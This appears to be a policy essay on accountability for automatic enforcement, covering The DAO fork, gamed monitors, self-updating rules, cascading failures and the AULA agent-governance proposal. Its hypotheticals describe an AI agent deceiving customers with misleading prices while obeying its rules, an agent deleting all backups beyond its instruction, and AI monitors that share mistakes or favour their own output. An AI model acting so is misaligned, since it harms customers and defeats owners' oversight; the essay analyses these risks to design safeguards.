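Supporters of Ethereum Classic declared in 2016 that "code is law" and that nobody should reverse a transaction for any reason. They argued that people around the world have different laws and beliefs, so no majority is entitled to decide whose money is legitimate. They also called the poll unrepresentative and complained that the Ethereum Foundation had described it as unofficial until the day before deciding to fork. The rushed fork also caused losses because it had no safeguard against copying a payment from one network to the other.

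Supporters of the fork saw the theft as proof that such programs need better engineering and a way for people to step in. One of Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) argued that the programs need "escape hatches". Sirer writes that security audits became standard practice after the attack, and he thinks the world is now ready for a better DAO.

The objectors were right that the rescue relied on improvised power. Todd's *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* quotes a message from Slock.it, the company that developed The DAO's code, asking for the identity of anyone organising opposition to the fork. Slock.it was not a neutral judge. But the objectors' rule would have let a thief keep $60 million because of a programming mistake.

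Ethereum Classic is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum. That shows developers and investors preferred Ethereum, but not which side was right. The fork also shows that people never completely lost control of The DAO. Developers, miners and owners of ether could change the ledger together, but they had no agreed procedure for deciding when to do so. They also needed the waiting period, because if the attacker had already sold the ether to thousands of buyers, taking it back would have meant taking it from innocent people.

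### Other ways automatic enforcement can fail

The DAO's attacker satisfied the code while defeating its purpose, and people can do the same to a monitor, because it usually measures something easier to observe than the conduct the rule targets. For example, American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some customers with money to hide deposited $9,000 at a time. Congress eventually made it a crime to split up deposits to avoid a report.

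AI agents, too, can obey their rules and still do harm. Blycha and colleagues describe an owner who tells an agent to run a profitable online business, limits the value of each sale, and lists the approved customers. The agent can obey both rules while charging prices that mislead those customers. Adding rules doesn't always help, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a new constraint can lead an agent to act in ways that nobody anticipated.

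Using one AI model to watch another creates a different problem, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 500. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches all but 25 of those. But if the second misses 60% of whatever the first one misses, 300 get through, when the owner may have expected 25.

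The problem may be worst when the monitor is a copy of the agent. If the agent misreads an instruction to delete old backups as permission to delete all of them, the monitor may make the same mistake. Blycha and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and others, who found that a language model acting as a judge recognises its own output and scores it higher than other models' output. Using a different model as the monitor helps, though two models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

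A system that updates its own rules can also gradually come to enforce rules that no person approved. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city where software coordinates public services and sets its own intermediate goals. The software sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents, which seem to justify the patrols.

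Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one starts with 60 of the city's 100 patrols and therefore records 60% of the incidents. If the software assigns patrols in proportion to recorded incidents, the split stays at 60 to 40, and no one can tell from the data that the districts have equal crime. If it moves five patrols a month to whichever district records more incidents, the first district has all 100 after eight months. Each month's change follows from the data, but no official chose the result, and Santoro thinks no single official could fully explain it. AGIL's adaptive layer would run a similar risk if it changed rules without approval.

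One automatic action can also set off others. In March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The plant automatically shut down the reactor, started backup pumps and opened a valve to relieve pressure. The valve jammed open, and the core's cooling water drained away. Operators in the control room had misleading information about the water level, so they switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

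Newspapers blamed human error, and Elish regards the operators as another moral crumple zone. But a presidential commission found that the accident would have been minor without human failures, so the case also counts against letting people override a machine they can't see into.

Automatic enforcement could set off a chain of actions across several companies. Suppose a monitor suspends a hospital's payment agent. A supplier's software then stops deliveries because a payment was missed, and an insurer's software marks the hospital as a higher risk. Every program has applied its own rule correctly, but nobody decided that the hospital should run short of supplies, and no one person can reverse all three actions. If each company's software waited before acting, someone would have time to telephone the hospital.

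Finally, whoever writes the rules gains power, because software carries out whatever instructions it is given. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded such "unswervingly dutiful" troops as a programmer does. Human staff can refuse orders, which is sometimes useful. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations had alerted the public, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. If software had controlled the prosecutor's appointment, Nixon would have needed only one person willing to change a setting.

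Officials can also refuse to carry out good laws. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black pupils out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. An AI agent might also refuse an unlawful order if its developer trained it to, but the developer would then decide which orders it refused.

### AULA

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal meant to ensure that someone answers for every AI agent. They argue that current software can confirm that an agent has permission to open a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to give the permission.

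Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy supplies. AULA would work roughly like this:

1. **Registration:** The hospital enters the agent in an independent registry, which ties it to an identified legal person. The public can check that the agent has a registered owner and that nobody has revoked its authority. The registrar keeps the owner's name private unless the law requires disclosure.
2. **Mandate:** A responsible person approves a legal document, written in both ordinary language and code, that sets out what the agent may do. It might allow purchases of up to $20,000 from approved suppliers.
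3. **Checking:** Before each purchase, a program called a legal interlock allows it, denies it or escalates it to the responsible person. If the interlock lacks the information to decide, it forwards the case to a central system. The supplier has an interlock too, which makes its own check.
4. **Revocation:** The hospital can withdraw the agent's authority. This cancels the agent's credentials and those of any other agents it has delegated work to, and suppliers' interlocks then refuse its orders.

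Blycha and colleagues call the mandate "judgment written in advance". They compare it to an investor's instruction to sell shares at a set price. Even if the sale happens while the investor is asleep, it can still fairly be called the investor's decision. One person can therefore answer for thousands of purchases without reviewing each one.

AULA also addresses drift with a learning program that could study how the responsible person decides escalated cases. The program could only narrow the agent's authority or ask for more approvals, and widening that authority would require a person's consent. Restricting the agent still carries risk, because if the program wrongly stopped the hospital's agent from completing an order, the hospital might break a contract.

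Under common law, a hospital that revokes its agent's authority may still be bound by the agent's later orders if the supplier had no way of knowing about the revocation. AULA limits this risk by giving credentials an expiry time. If the hospital revokes a one-hour credential at 12:05 that was due to expire at 1:00, a supplier that hasn't received the news could keep accepting orders for up to 55 minutes. Ten-minute credentials would shorten that gap, but the agent would have to stop work whenever it was disconnected for more than ten minutes.

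Blycha and colleagues acknowledge many unsolved problems. A badly drafted mandate "can cause more harm than it prevents". If the hospital's interlock and the supplier's reach different verdicts, the system usually detects the conflict only after the purchase. People can still run unregistered agents, and registered organisations can do little except refuse to deal with them. AULA also lacks a formal proof that its safeguards work and a complete account of how someone might attack it. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to compare the harm agents cause with and without AULA, but haven't yet reported the results.

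They consider harm to outsiders the most significant legal question they leave open. A contract between the hospital and its supplier can divide the losses between them, but it doesn't cover a patient who receives the wrong drug. The patient would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

AULA could also create new moral crumple zones. It records each approval against a named person, and a careless approval counts as much as a careful one. If the hospital sent a junior buyer 300 requests a day, the records would make it easy to blame the buyer for the one that went wrong. AULA offers some protection, since the mandate sets a rate of escalation, and too many requests can narrow the agent's authority or bring in a second approver. An investigator should therefore look at who approved the mandate as well as who approved the purchase.

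### Simpler remedies

AULA is designed mainly for organisations whose agents deal with one another. The tenant who lost a flat has not signed a contract with the city's software, and simpler remedies may serve them better.

One way to make someone accountable for an automated system is to name an officer who answers for all of it. British regulators have required banks to give named senior managers this kind of responsibility since 2016. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many couldn't use their accounts. The bank had relied on a supplier for the move, but its chief information officer at the time was still responsible for supervising that supplier, and regulators fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to do so.

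Naming a responsible officer isn't enough. American aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and Elish argues that this responsibility hasn't changed even as automation has taken over much of the control. The officer therefore needs the power to switch the system off and enough staff to find out what it is doing. Santoro would also have legislators and city leaders limit what software may optimise before a city uses it, and would make vendors show that their products stay within those limits before they win a contract. That would make it harder for the rule's author and the vendor to blame each other.

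Published error rates would let the public judge whether the officer is doing the job well. Michigan's agency released its reversal figures only after it had stopped making automatic fraud findings. A yearly check of a few hundred random cases could have exposed the problem much sooner. Someone outside the agency should choose the cases and the measure, or the agency may find ways to improve the statistic without reducing its mistakes. Publishing the rates wouldn't compensate the tenant, but it could provide evidence for a lawsuit.

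An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a system should continue. In July 2018, New York City had to switch off most of its school-zone speed cameras because state legislators had let the law that authorised them lapse. An emergency order restored them before the school year began. The episode shows that expiry can stop a system, but also that a political dispute can cause a useful one to expire. Legislators may also renew a bad system without reviewing it, so each renewal should depend on up-to-date error rates. If the software updates itself, the officer should have to approve its current rules, since they may differ from the ones legislators first authorised.

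Compensation without proof of fault would help the tenant most, because the tenant would need to show only that the decision was wrong. The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and funds the payments with a small tax on each dose. A similar scheme for automatic enforcement could pay people whenever an agency or court reversed a sanction. Robodebt's victims and Michigan's would then not have had to show which official or vendor was at fault.

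It would also make mistakes expensive. Suppose a system imposes 100,000 sanctions a year, 2% of them wrongly, and the agency pays $500 in compensation for each wrongful one. The total is $1 million, or $10 per sanction. The agency's budget office would probably notice if the error rate rose to 20%, because the total would rise to $10 million.

As with compensation for wrongful holds, having to pay gives the agency a reason not to admit its mistakes, so the agency would still need the outside checks. A rich agency might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost and keep wrongly sanctioning 2,000 people a year, so someone still needs the power to stop the system.
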